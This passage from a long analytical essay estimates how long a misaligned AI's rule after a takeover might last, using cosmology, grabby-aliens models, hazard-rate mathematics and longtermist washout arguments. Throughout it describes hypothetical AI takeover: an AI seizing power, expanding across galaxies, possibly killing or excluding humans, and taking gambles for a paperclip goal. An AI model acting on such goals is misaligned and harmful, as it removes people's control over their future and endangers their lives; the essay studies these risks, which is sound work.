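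The balance between attack and defence would also matter. If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill suggests they might be, the loyal colonies couldn't retake the 100 that had changed, and those 100 couldn't conquer their neighbours. The divergence would be permanent but small. If attack were easier, the loyal majority would probably defeat a lone rebel, but a rebel that gained a decisive advantage could conquer all the other colonies.

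Surviving humans could also benefit from strong defences if they reached a star system before the AI did. They would have to escape early. Forethought notes that once the AI's colonists controlled everything within reach, there would probably be nowhere left to build a rival civilisation.

### Galaxies that lose contact

Colonies within one galaxy can keep exchanging messages for as long as they last, but most colonies in different galaxies can't, because the expansion of space is accelerating. Light that leaves the Milky Way today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.6 billion light years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls this region the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, roughly 5% of those astronomers can observe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) adds that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already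 beyond this distance.

In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) treats the 16.6 billion light years as a budget. A ship that travels a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of the speed of light uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the meantime. Each message between the new colony and home then uses up another *R*. The farthest colony that can exchange *n* messages with home is therefore at a distance of

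*R* = 16.6*v* ÷ (1 + *nv*) billion light years.

A faster expansion reaches more galaxies, but a smaller share of them can stay in touch with home. Olson's formula gives these figures for an AI that expands as far as it can:

| Expansion speed | Colonies that can never signal home | Colonies that can signal home and receive a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 25% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
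| 50% | 70% | 12.5% |
| Almost light speed | 87.5% | 4% |

Contact would be limited even with nearby galaxies. NGC 300, about 6 million light years away, is the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that gravity binds to the Milky Way. Olson calculates that a colony there could exchange only about 2,770 messages with home before the end of time, and a colony in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, about 70. On the same cosmological figures, the last message that could reach NGC 300 would leave in roughly 140 billion years.

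Some AI systems would have no reason to expand this far. Bostrom has argued that even an AI that cared only about its home planet might gather resources across the cosmos to improve its calculations and defences, but Olson points out that colonies too distant to send anything back would be worthless to it. A paperclip maximiser would keep expanding, because paperclips it never observed would still count towards its goal. Expansion could also continue without a shared goal if the machines in each galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next. Machines could then fill the affectable universe while their goals varied between galaxies.

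### Would the AI meet aliens?

Forethought considers alien civilisations the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable lock-in, because they could already be stronger than the AI at first contact. Hanson estimates that first contact is roughly a billion years away. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) describe the model behind such estimates in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it keeps expanding, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. They assume all such civilisations expand at the same speed.

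The model is meant to explain why our civilisation arose so early. Suppose life has to pass through several "hard steps" to produce a civilisation, each so improbable that it usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps in time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*, so with six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation. Most stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about 2,000, so most civilisations should arise much later than ours. Hanson and colleagues argue that civilisations like ours have to arise early, because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and nobody like us can arise in a region they already control.

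They estimate three quantities from evidence:

- **The number of hard steps.** If *e* hard steps happened during Earth's roughly 5.4 billion habitable years, the average gap between them should be 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years, and so should the time left over at the end. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests four steps. Life took perhaps 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen. After adjustments for applying the rule to whole galaxies, Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
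- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** They treat the present date as a typical time for one to start, on the assumption that humanity's descendants have some chance of becoming one.
- **How fast they expand.** Nobody has seen a region that aliens have changed. Slow expansion would make such regions visible long before they reached us, but fast expansion would give little warning. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilisation that started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it arrived. At 90% of light speed, it would be visible for only about 110 million. Hanson and colleagues infer a speed of more than half that of light.

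"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" concludes that grabby (rapidly expanding) civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If one started from Earth soon, it would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If the chance that a grabby civilisation has appeared by a given time grows as the sixth power of that time, and such civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the chance of contact is 25% within about 490 million years and 75% within 2.2 billion. An AI that stayed on Earth would have about twice as long, because only the aliens would be travelling.

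### How good is the estimate?

The most direct criticism, made by Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, is that complex cells, animals and humans may have appeared late because Earth's surface wasn't suitable for them earlier. Once conditions were right, each step may have been fairly likely. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation. If they are right, the main reason for thinking that humans arrived surprisingly early is much weaker. But intelligent life would also be more common, so an AI would be less likely to have the universe to itself unless other civilisations hardly ever expanded.

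The astronomer David Kipping thinks alien civilisations may hardly ever expand. He also suggests that small, long-lived stars can't support life like ours, which would remove most of the puzzle about timing. He objects, too, that nobody could test the claim that aliens travel close to the speed of light. Hanson replied in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that he infers the speed from the empty sky, and that it's hard to believe almost no civilisation would expand when fast interstellar travel already looks possible.

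Kipping has since built a simpler model, without hard steps, in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026). It assumes only a rate at which galaxies launch self-spreading machines, the machines' speed and a date when launches become possible. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the machines moved at a tenth of the speed of light, launches from only one galaxy in a million would have filled half the universe by today. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Ten times as many launches would fill 99.9%. Only a narrow range of launch rates therefore separates an almost empty universe from an almost full one, but the model doesn't establish which side of that range the true rate falls on.

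The answer also depends on a dispute about how to reason from our own existence, which Tristan Cook examined in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, Cook is almost certain that an expanding civilisation from Earth could encounter many grabby ones. Under the self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, Cook is about 85% confident that there are none within reach. The 85% figure depends heavily on whether one thinks planets around long-lived stars are habitable. Cook describes one plausible world in which aliens typically become visible from Earth in about 1.5 billion years, and another in which it takes more than 20 billion.

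The empty sky may also be weaker evidence than it looks. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machines might spread without making changes that distant astronomers could notice. Aliens could then be expanding more slowly than Hanson and colleagues think. But this wouldn't change their estimate of when contact happens, because in their model slower civilisations are also closer together.

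MacAskill guesses that if all life on Earth died out, aliens would have about a 50% chance of eventually settling this part of the universe. Estimates differ so much that a much more confident view in either direction would be hard to defend. If contact happens at all, a reasonable guess is that it would take about a billion years.

### What contact would do to a lock-in

Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about what happens after two grabby civilisations meet. The two might fight or keep peaceful borders. If defence is much easier than attack, aliens would stop the AI from expanding further without shortening the lock-in. The AI would keep the territory it had, and could go on pursuing its goal across millions of galaxies.

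Even a losing war could take a very long time. Suppose the AI has expanded at half the speed of light for a billion years and controls everything within 500 million light years of Earth (again ignoring the expansion of space). News of an encounter at the border would take 500 million years to reach Earth, and invaders moving at half the speed of light would take a billion. By then both sides would probably have reached technological maturity, so neither could expect to win through a new invention. The AI's main disadvantage might be its smaller size, if the aliens had started expanding much earlier.

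A regime that had frozen its technology on Earth would be in far more danger. It would face an alien civilisation that might hold 100,000 galaxies or more, and it couldn't catch up. If the aliens won, the AI's rule would end, but this would help surviving humans only if the aliens wanted to help them.

Hanson and colleagues also mention that a civilisation might trigger the decay of a "false vacuum", a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming, and no border could stop it from destroying everything it reached.

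### Disasters and the end of the Earth

Asteroids and supervolcanoes are a much smaller threat to machines than to people because machines can survive without sunlight or plants. Forethought adds that even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit Earth in the last 100 million years, did most of its worldwide damage through the atmosphere. A much larger one could melt the planet's surface, but such objects are far rarer, and an advanced AI could probably detect and deflect them. Biological pandemics wouldn't affect the AI. A self-spreading software fault might, but copies protected by error correction would hardly ever mutate. Once the AI had bases around other stars, no disaster on Earth could destroy all of it.

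An AI that stayed on Earth would have a long but limited time. Mills and colleagues cite models in which the biosphere, or at least land plants, dies out in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years because the planet becomes too hot or the air contains too little carbon dioxide. Machines don't need carbon dioxide and might tolerate more heat, so they could outlast the plants. But the Sun will probably swallow Earth in 7 to 8 billion years, which would destroy any AI still confined to it.

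An AI that could travel between stars would have plenty of time to leave Earth. Mills and colleagues note that even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, a tenth of the shortest estimate of how long the biosphere will last. The AI could then move to small stars. According to Hanson and colleagues, the longest-lived of these burn for roughly 20 trillion years, so starlight alone could supply enough energy for a trillion-year lock-in.

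### When the energy runs out

No amount of planning would let an AI escape the second law of thermodynamics, under which an isolated system eventually runs out of usable energy. After the last stars burned out, an AI could live on stored fuel and think more slowly to make it last. The physicist Freeman Dyson had hoped that life could continue forever in an expanding universe. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (1999) conclude that eternal life is implausible in any universe, and that if a cosmological constant dominates ours, as the accelerating expansion suggests, no civilisation can last forever. They add that the death of stars, or possibly the decay of matter, might become a constraint sooner than the ultimate limits they calculate.

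Standard cosmology might also be wrong. Forethought mentions a Big Rip, in which expansion would eventually tear everything apart, though current theory doesn't predict one. Either ending would stop the AI but leave no usable future for anyone else.

### What ends a lock-in and what only divides it

The effect of most of these threats depends on whether the AI has left Earth.

| Threat | When it matters | AI confined to Earth | AI spread across many stars |
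|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | At any time | Probably survives | Loses one planet at most |
| Earth becoming uninhabitable | 1–8 billion years | Ends | Continues elsewhere |
| Light delay | From the first colony | No effect | Divides |
| Galaxies moving out of reach | Now to about 140 billion years | No effect | Divides permanently |
| Alien civilisations | Perhaps 0.2–2 billion years, if ever | Probably ends if they are hostile | Stops growing, and may end |
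| Loss of usable energy | Trillions of years or more | Has already ended | Ends |

For an AI that can travel between stars, aliens are the only threat discussed here that seems at all likely to end its rule everywhere within the next trillion years. The expansion of space eventually removes that threat too, because no outsider can invade a group of galaxies once it is out of reach of all the others.

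Division also makes both complete success and complete failure less likely. Suppose the AI's territory splits into 1,000 isolated groups of galaxies, each with an independent 1% chance of losing the original goal. On average, about ten would lose it. The chance that all 1,000 kept it would be about 0.004%, and the chance that all of them lost it would be one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. That calculation fails if every group inherited a flaw from the founding design, because they could then all go wrong in the same way even without contact.

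## How long would a lock-in last if it could fail in any year?

Errors, drift, rivals, decay or aliens could end a lock-in in any given year. The simplest way to combine these risks is to use a single hazard rate, *k*, which is the chance that the lock-in ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If *k* never changes, the chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *k*)ᵗ, which for small *k* is almost exactly e^(−*kt*). The lock-in then lasts 1/*k* years on average, but has a 50% chance of ending within about 0.7/*k* years.

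When the causes that could end a lock-in are independent and rare, their rates add up, so a cause that is much more likely than the rest largely determines how long the lock-in lasts. Suppose six causes each have a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of ending the lock-in, and a seventh has a one-in-a-million chance. The lock-in will last about a million years on average, and removing the first six causes would add only about six years. To argue that a lock-in would eventually end, a sceptic therefore needs only one cause that the AI can't suppress.

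### A guess at the rate

The LessWrong essay about a hypothetical paperclip maximiser switching from suffering minds to happy ones also includes a guess at *k*, with about 50% confidence that it lies between one in 100,000 and one in a trillion.

| Chance of ending each year | Average duration | Chance of lasting a million years | A billion years | A trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.005% | practically none | practically none |
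| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 37% | practically none | practically none |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 99% | 0.005% | practically none |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion years | 99.9% | 37% | practically none |
| 1 in 100 billion | 100 billion years | 99.999% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 trillion years | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |

Neither end of the range has much support. The low end assumes that AI systems might be orders of magnitude better than humans at preventing catastrophes. The high end comes from telephone, computer and electrical systems, which aim to work 99.999% of the time. That target allows about five minutes of downtime a year, which, as the essayist admits, isn't the same as a one-in-100,000 chance of stopping forever. The range also extends from a regime too brief to count as a lock-in to one that outlasts most stars.

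The essayist separates failure by catastrophe from a change of course that the AI itself prefers. A more capable AI should suffer fewer catastrophes, but it may change course more often because it will find better ways to get what it wants. The essayist compares this to factory farming, which might end because new technology makes it unnecessary or because people decide that it conflicts with their values. Such changes mostly leave a misaligned AI in power, so they shouldn't count towards the hazard rate of its rule.

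Some AI systems might also deliberately accept a risk of catastrophe. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can take a gamble that has a 10% chance of destroying it and a 0.1% chance of producing 10,000 times as many paperclips as it otherwise expects. If it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it will accept, because the possible gain adds about ten times the current expected number while the risk of destruction subtracts only a tenth of it. That one gamble carries about the same risk of destruction as 100,000 years at an annual hazard rate of one in a million.

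The hazard rate also limits how much space the AI reaches. An AI that expands at a fraction *s* of the speed of light controls a sphere of volume (4/3)π(*st*)³ cubic light years after *t* years. The essay offers a formula for the expected volume and notes that it converges to a finite value. With a constant hazard rate, averaging over every possible end date gives

*V* = 8π*s*³/*k*³.

Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a hazard rate ten times lower means the lock-in lasts ten times as long and covers a thousand times as much space by the time it ends.

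### When each period of rule secures a longer one

A ruler, unlike a radioactive atom, might become harder to remove as time passes, so the yearly chance of failure might not stay constant. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, illustrates lock-in escape velocity with a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for ten years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone knows how to rule indefinitely. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* adds that control can also deepen. A group might at first only keep itself in power and later lock in particular laws or values, without ever having had a grand plan.

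Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of failure is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance that the lock-in never ends is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. If the periods last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, nearly nine-tenths of the total risk falls in the first 70 years. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, describes such cases by how long a subject would have to face its initial risk to match all the risk it will ever face. Here that is about two periods at 10%, since 0.9² is also 81%.

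A lock-in with a constant 10% chance of failing in each period is certain to end eventually, but it could last a very long time if each period is twice as long as the one before. If the first period lasts ten years, the lock-in has a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods, or 1.3 million years, and a 6% chance of surviving 27, or 1.3 billion years. Its average duration is infinite, because each period is twice as long as the previous one but only 10% less likely to be survived. If every period lasted ten years instead, the lock-in would have a 0.003% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

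For a lock-in to have some chance of never ending, its chance of failure must fall fast enough that the chances for all the periods add up to a finite total. In the halving example, they add up to 20%. If they fell more slowly, as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the period's number), their total would grow without limit and the lock-in would eventually end.

*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) uses this rule to calculate how many backups something would need for a chance of surviving forever. If the copies fail independently and survivors replace the lost ones, the number of copies has to grow only with the logarithm of time. Even if each copy had a 10% chance of being destroyed every year, it would be enough for the number to grow to about 13 after a billion years and 17 after a trillion. If half the copies always shared the same fate,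 roughly doubling the total would make up for it.

As Eubanks points out, any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys every copy, however small, brings the chance of surviving forever back to zero. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice. This rules out literal permanence, which the eventual loss of usable energy probably rules out anyway, but a lock-in could still last a trillion years. A shared risk of one in 100 trillion per year would end only about 1% of lock-ins by then.

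The rate could also rise again. The LessWrong essayist expects it to be high while the AI still has competitors on Earth, to fall as the AI expands and its technology matures, and to rise when the AI meets other civilisations or starts to run short of resources. The early years could matter a great deal, because fifty years at 1% a year would carry as much risk as five billion years at one in ten billion a year.

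### Not knowing the rate

If someone thinks *k* is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a trillion, the expected duration is half of a million years plus half of a trillion, or about 500 billion years. All but a millionth of that comes from the one-in-a-trillion case. Averaging the two rates first would give about one in two million, which implies a duration of two million years and is too short by a factor of 250,000. The expected duration is still a poor guide to how long the lock-in would probably last, because there is a 50% chance that it ends within about 11 million years.

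If this lock-in survived for ten million years, an observer would lower their estimate of the chance that it was the fragile kind from 50% to about one in 22,000. Their estimate of the chance of failure in the next year would fall from one in two million to about one in 22 billion, even though the AI had become no more secure.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, examines this pattern, in which things that have already lasted a long time can be expected to last longer still. If every constant rate between zero and some maximum *K* is equally likely, the chance of lasting *t* years is the average of all the separate curves:

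(1 − e^(−*Kt*)) ÷ *Kt*.

For large *t* this is close to 1/(*Kt*), which shrinks far more slowly than an exponential. A lock-in that has lasted for such a time *t* has about a 50% chance of lasting to 2*t*.

The answer depends heavily on how someone spreads their uncertainty:

| Belief about the hazard rate | Chance of lasting a million years | A billion years | A trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
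| Exactly 1 in 200,000 | 0.7% | practically none | practically none |
| Between 0 and 1 in 100,000, with every rate equally likely | 10% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion, with every factor of ten equally likely | 82% | 39% | 1.4% |

The second belief has the same average rate as the first but implies a real chance that the lock-in lasts a million years, even though it puts nine-tenths of the probability on rates above one in a million. The third seems more reasonable for a number that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a million, though it treats it as certain that *k* lies in a range the essayist was only 50% confident in.

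Ord also explains that the effect disappears if *k* is certain to be above some floor, because the chance of survival then eventually falls exponentially again. A floor of one in a billion a year would make a trillion-year lock-in practically impossible, however uncertain everything else was. A sceptic would therefore have a much stronger case if they could find a cause of failure that no AI could push below a known rate. Hostile aliens are perhaps the best candidate, but there may be none within reach.

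The effect also disappears if the hazard rate rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age. It can persist if the rate rises more slowly, in proportion to some power of time, and nobody knows how high the rate was at the start. A regime whose growing rigidity made it more likely to fail each century might therefore still look more likely to last after a million years than it did at the start, as long as the risk didn't rise exponentially.

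Assuming a constant failure rate can lead to badly wrong estimates over long periods. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gives up his earlier assumption that AI agents fail at a constant rate as they work through a task. Gus Hamilton had analysed results from the AI evaluator METR and found that the rate fell as the task went on, for every model. On Hamilton's typical figures, an agent that completes half of all tasks of a certain length would complete about 6% of tasks ten times as long, compared with 0.1% if the rate were constant. Completing a task is very different from ruling a planet, so this isn't evidence that a regime's hazard rate would fall, but it shows the risk of extrapolating from a short record.

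### How long a takeover would make a difference

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses the same mathematics to model how long the benefit of preventing a disaster would last. The benefit would end if humanity survived the first disaster but succumbed to a later one, or if humanity died out and another civilisation took its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether anyone prevented the original disaster. If such events occur at a combined rate *r*, the chance that the benefit still exists after *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

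An AI takeover can stop mattering in two ways. The AI's rule might end and leave a future that no longer depends on whether the takeover happened. Or, without the takeover, human civilisation might have lost control to a similar AI later on. Suppose the chance of the first is one in a billion per year, and the chance of the second is one in a million. The AI would rule for a billion years on average, but the takeover would make a difference for only about a million, because by then humans would probably have lost control anyway.

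Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. He uses mostly pessimistic figures for what the spending on extinction risk can achieve, and counts benefits that begin 1,000 years from now. If people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing extinction risk does more good whenever *r* is below about one in 7,400 per year. If they stay on Earth, *r* has to be below about one in 80 million per year.

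In the version with space settlement, at a rate of one in 100,000, reducing extinction risk is worth about 33,000 times as much as the health programme, and 99% of that value arrives within about a million years. At a rate of one in ten billion, it is worth about 4 × 10¹⁹ times as much, with the value spread over 100 billion years. Over parts of the range, lowering the rate by a factor of ten multiplies the result by about 10,000, because the benefit lasts ten times as long and extends over a thousand times as much space.

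Tarsney keeps *r* constant partly for simplicity and partly because it makes his own position harder to defend. He also argues that dangers may not fade, since hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined today's most worrying risks. New technology may bring new dangers as fast as people deal with the old ones. Until it reached technological maturity, a ruling AI could have the same problem, which would keep it from reaching escape velocity.

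Uncertainty dominates Tarsney's results too. He supposes a one-in-a-thousand chance that people ever settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is as low as one in a million. He still finds that reducing extinction risk is at least 47 times better than the health programme, but he is uneasy about a conclusion that can depend on such small probabilities. The same unease should apply to estimates of how long a lock-in would last. Someone who is 99.9% sure that *k* is one in a million, and gives the remaining 0.1% to one in a trillion, would get an expected duration of about a billion years.

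### Partial endings and linked failures

The AI's original goal, its rule and the exclusion of humans could each have a different yearly chance of ending, so a lock-in could end in part, which a single hazard rate doesn't capture. Suppose the yearly chances are one in a million for the original goal, one in 100 million for rule by the AI and its successors, and one in ten billion for the exclusion of humans. They would then last an average of a million, 100 million and ten billion years, respectively.

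A lock-in can also end in some places before others. If each of the 1,000 isolated groups of galaxies in the earlier example had an independent one-in-a-billion chance per year of losing the goal, the first would lose it after a million years on average and the last after about 7.5 billion. If a shared flaw instead created a one-in-a-billion chance per year of all the groups losing it at once, the whole lock-in would last a billion years on average. The expected amount of territory still serving the goal at any given time is the same in both cases.

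Even a weak link between failures can make a lock-in much shorter. Suppose a regime ends only if two safeguards fail in the same year, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in any given year. If the failures are independent, the regime lasts about a million years on average. If the failure of the first safeguard also has a 1% chance of bringing down the second, the average drops to about 91,000 years. A thousand years of records would contain about one failure of the first safeguard on average, far too few to reveal the link.

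## If the lock-in ends, are the stakes any smaller?

The end of a misaligned AI's rule would help people only if something better replaced it. At least six things could follow:

- Surviving humans, or beings they would recognise as heirs, take control again.
- AI systems with some other goal rule instead.
- Rivals go on competing, and selection produces an outcome that nobody chose.
- Aliens take over the territory.
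- The machine civilisation collapses and nobody replaces it.
- The AI or its successors reflect on morality and arrive at better values, if reflection leads there.

Humans could return to power only if some survived, and they might. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone within 300 years. If the AI had no reason to keep people alive, he thinks they would all die, probably as a by-product of industry that boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart. But sparing them would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough for the AI to spare them.

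The descendants of the people who lost control would then have to survive for as long as the lock-in lasted, under a ruler that controlled their food and living space. If they had a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year (an invented figure), the chance that anyone was left after a million years would be about 37%. A million years is more than three times as long as our species has existed, so the survivors might have little in common with those ancestors.

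What follows also depends on what ends the lock-in:

| What ends the lock-in | What probably follows | What surviving humans might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and hardware faults | Another AI goal, or machines that stop working | Little, unless the machines stop |
| Drift or a failed handover | Another AI goal, or better values if moral reflection caused the change | Little, unless the new values include them |
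| Competition | An outcome set by selection, perhaps followed by a new lock-in | A brief chance to trade their support |
| Decay | Collapse, or a less rigid AI system | Perhaps their best chance to retake control |
| Cases the goal doesn't settle | The same AI with a new reading of its goal | A share of power, for a few goals |
| Distance | Different AI goals in different places | A refuge, if they got there first |
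| Aliens | Alien control | Whatever the aliens allow |
| Loss of usable energy | Nothing | Nothing |

Several of these mechanisms would mainly replace one AI goal with another. If an error changed an AI's goal about paperclips, the new goal would probably also be one that people don't care about, because random changes don't tend to move goals towards human values.

The regime's decay offers more hope if some humans survive, because a rigid regime might handle an unfamiliar revolt badly, but its collapse could also kill people who depended on the AI's machines for food. If humans had died out but most other mammals had survived, a new civilisation might still arise. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks another species would more likely than not build one in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. That could not happen if the AI had boiled the oceans.

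### Why what follows matters more than duration

Let *b* be the share of the best achievable future that people would reach if they stayed in control. If an AI takes over, assume that nothing valuable happens during the *T* years of its rule, and that whatever follows achieves an expected share *r* for the rest of the *H* years available. The share of value lost is then

*b* − *r*(1 − *T*/*H*).

With *b* = 0.5 and a lock-in that lasts a billion years out of a trillion (*T*/*H* = 0.001), the loss is 0.49 if *r* is 0.01, which is nearly everything people would have achieved. If *r* is 0.5, the loss is only 0.0005, although the AI rules for just as long.

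| Expected share afterwards (*r*) | Loss if the lock-in fills 0.1% of the time | 50% of the time | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An early end to the lock-in can never recover more than *r*. In the top row, it hardly matters whether the AI rules for a billion years or a trillion. Proof that lock-ins are short would therefore change our estimate of the stakes very little in that row, but almost completely in the bottom row.

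One way to estimate *r* is from the recovery chance, the probability that what follows the lock-in is as good as what would have happened without it. If every other outcome is worthless, *r* is the recovery chance multiplied by *b*. With *b* at 0.5, an *r* of 0.01 corresponds to a recovery chance of 2%.

The other outcomes may have some value, though. Here is a fuller estimate, in which all the probabilities and values are invented:

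| What follows | Probability | Share achieved | Contribution to *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored human rule | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Other AI goals | 60% | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Outcome set by selection | 15% | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| Alien control | 10% | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Collapse | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Convergence on better values | 5% | 0.8 | 0.04 |

These add up to an *r* of about 0.11 and a loss of about 0.39. Other AI goals are by far the most likely outcome but contribute only a tenth of *r*. Convergence on better values contributes more than a third. If convergence had a 50% chance and the probabilities of the other outcomes shrank in proportion, the loss would fall to about 0.06. Whether moral reflection tends to improve almost any mind is therefore one of the most important open questions here.

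The size of *b* is also uncertain, because keeping a misaligned AI out of power doesn't guarantee a good human future. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson compares AI takeover with human takeover. He expects AI systems to have better values than the average human, by human standards, but is much less certain about AI values than human ones. An AI that seized power would probably have far worse values than he expects of AI systems in general. Because the range of possible AI values is so wide, such an AI might be worse than a human who seized power, even if AI systems are better on average. But if the alternative were a dictator whose rule achieved a share of only 0.05, the loss from a worthless AI future would be at most 0.05.

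### Resources used up in the meantime

The formula assumes that whoever comes next inherits everything the AI started with. If only a fraction *f* is left, the loss becomes

*b* − *rf*(1 − *T*/*H*).

An AI that burned nine-tenths of the usable energy would leave *f* = 0.1. Even if whoever came next did as well as people would have, the loss in the billion-year example would be 0.45 instead of 0.0005. Someone could melt down the AI's paperclips and reuse the metal, but if the AI had made the iron by fusing lighter elements, nobody could recover the nuclear energy it had spent.

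An AI that stayed on Earth would use very few resources, but other galaxies would keep moving out of reach. If nobody set out for a billion years, roughly a sixth of the galaxies now within reach would become unreachable. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable. A lock-in of that length would take up 15% of a trillion-year future, yet it would put nearly all the resources that people could have used out of reach.

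### The case that a takeover washes out

The stakes would shrink if *r* were equal to *b*. People would then lose only the time the AI spent in power and whatever it used up. Those who expect this say that the effects of a takeover would "wash out". They are right only if the lock-in ends and the world that follows is as good, on average, as the one people would have built.

Thornley's *Summary* describes the events that end a benefit in Tarsney's model as either positive or negative. For a takeover, positive events, such as the rise of a new civilisation, raise *r* towards *b*, and negative events, such as a later catastrophe, lower *b* towards *r*. Either way, the takeover stops making a difference, but the future goes well only if *r* rises.

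Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that the stakes are smaller, and he gives heavy weight to AI's economic and medical benefits. Bostrom had argued that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because a civilisation that spread through space could support more than 10²³ lives. Barnett accepts this for an asteroid that would leave Earth lifeless. But AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so he calls their takeover a "catastrophe of replacement". He thinks it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but a short-term one. Anyone who claims that the stakes extend further would have to show that delaying AI would permanently and predictably improve the far future, and he points out that hardly anyone would believe such a claim about housing policy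 or a war.

Barnett therefore weighs the risk to people alive now against the benefits to them. He would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, which would save 800 million lives in expectation. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point. That delay would save 80 million lives in expectation, but he thinks it would also lead to nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress could have prevented.

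But if 10²³ lives are at stake, a difference of one part in ten trillion between the two futures would be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Barnett's conclusion therefore requires the expected difference to be almost exactly zero. That is a strong claim too, though it could be true if nobody can tell which future would be better, or if the difference disappears with time.

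Schwitzgebel defends a similar claim in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, that nobody can justifiably believe that anything they do today will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. He argues partly that people can't tell which actions would help. For example, humans may be bound to destroy themselves eventually, and by dying out peacefully now they would make room for a gentler species descended from dolphins or bonobos. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks such stories are as plausible as those in which preventing extinction turns out well. He also argues that any good influence would fade too quickly. Even if people secured good values, a 1% chance per million years of losing them would leave only a 0.004% chance that they lasted a billion years.

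Many people who think the effects of present actions eventually fade make an exception for human extinction. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that extinction is less of a special case than they suppose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another species would replace humans and, if none did, a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of space. The chance of it staying empty would then be only 25%. If those civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction is worth 75% less than it first appears.

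An AI takeover fits the exception even less well, because the AI's own civilisation would probably replace ours immediately. Someone who thinks it hopeless to predict or influence how good future civilisations will be therefore has no long-run reason to prevent a takeover. If they answer that the AI's civilisation would be predictably worse, they have accepted that an event this century could affect how good the far future is. They then need a reason to dismiss other such events, such as a dictator gaining control of the world.

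MacAskill himself thinks some effects will last, because AI-run institutions, immortality and technological maturity could remove most of what made past effects fade. That reply is only as strong as the case for lock-in, but his point about consistency holds even if lock-in is unlikely.

A difference can also matter without lasting a billion years. Thornley gives a version of Tarsney's model in which people never leave Earth, but their future civilisation supports at least 100 times as much value as Earth does today. In this version, spending $1 million to reduce the near-term risk of extinction by at least one in ten billion would do more good than spending it on public health, as long as the benefit had less than about a 0.6% chance of disappearing each year. At a 0.6% chance per year, the benefit would last only about 170 years on average.

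### Would human values have changed just as much?

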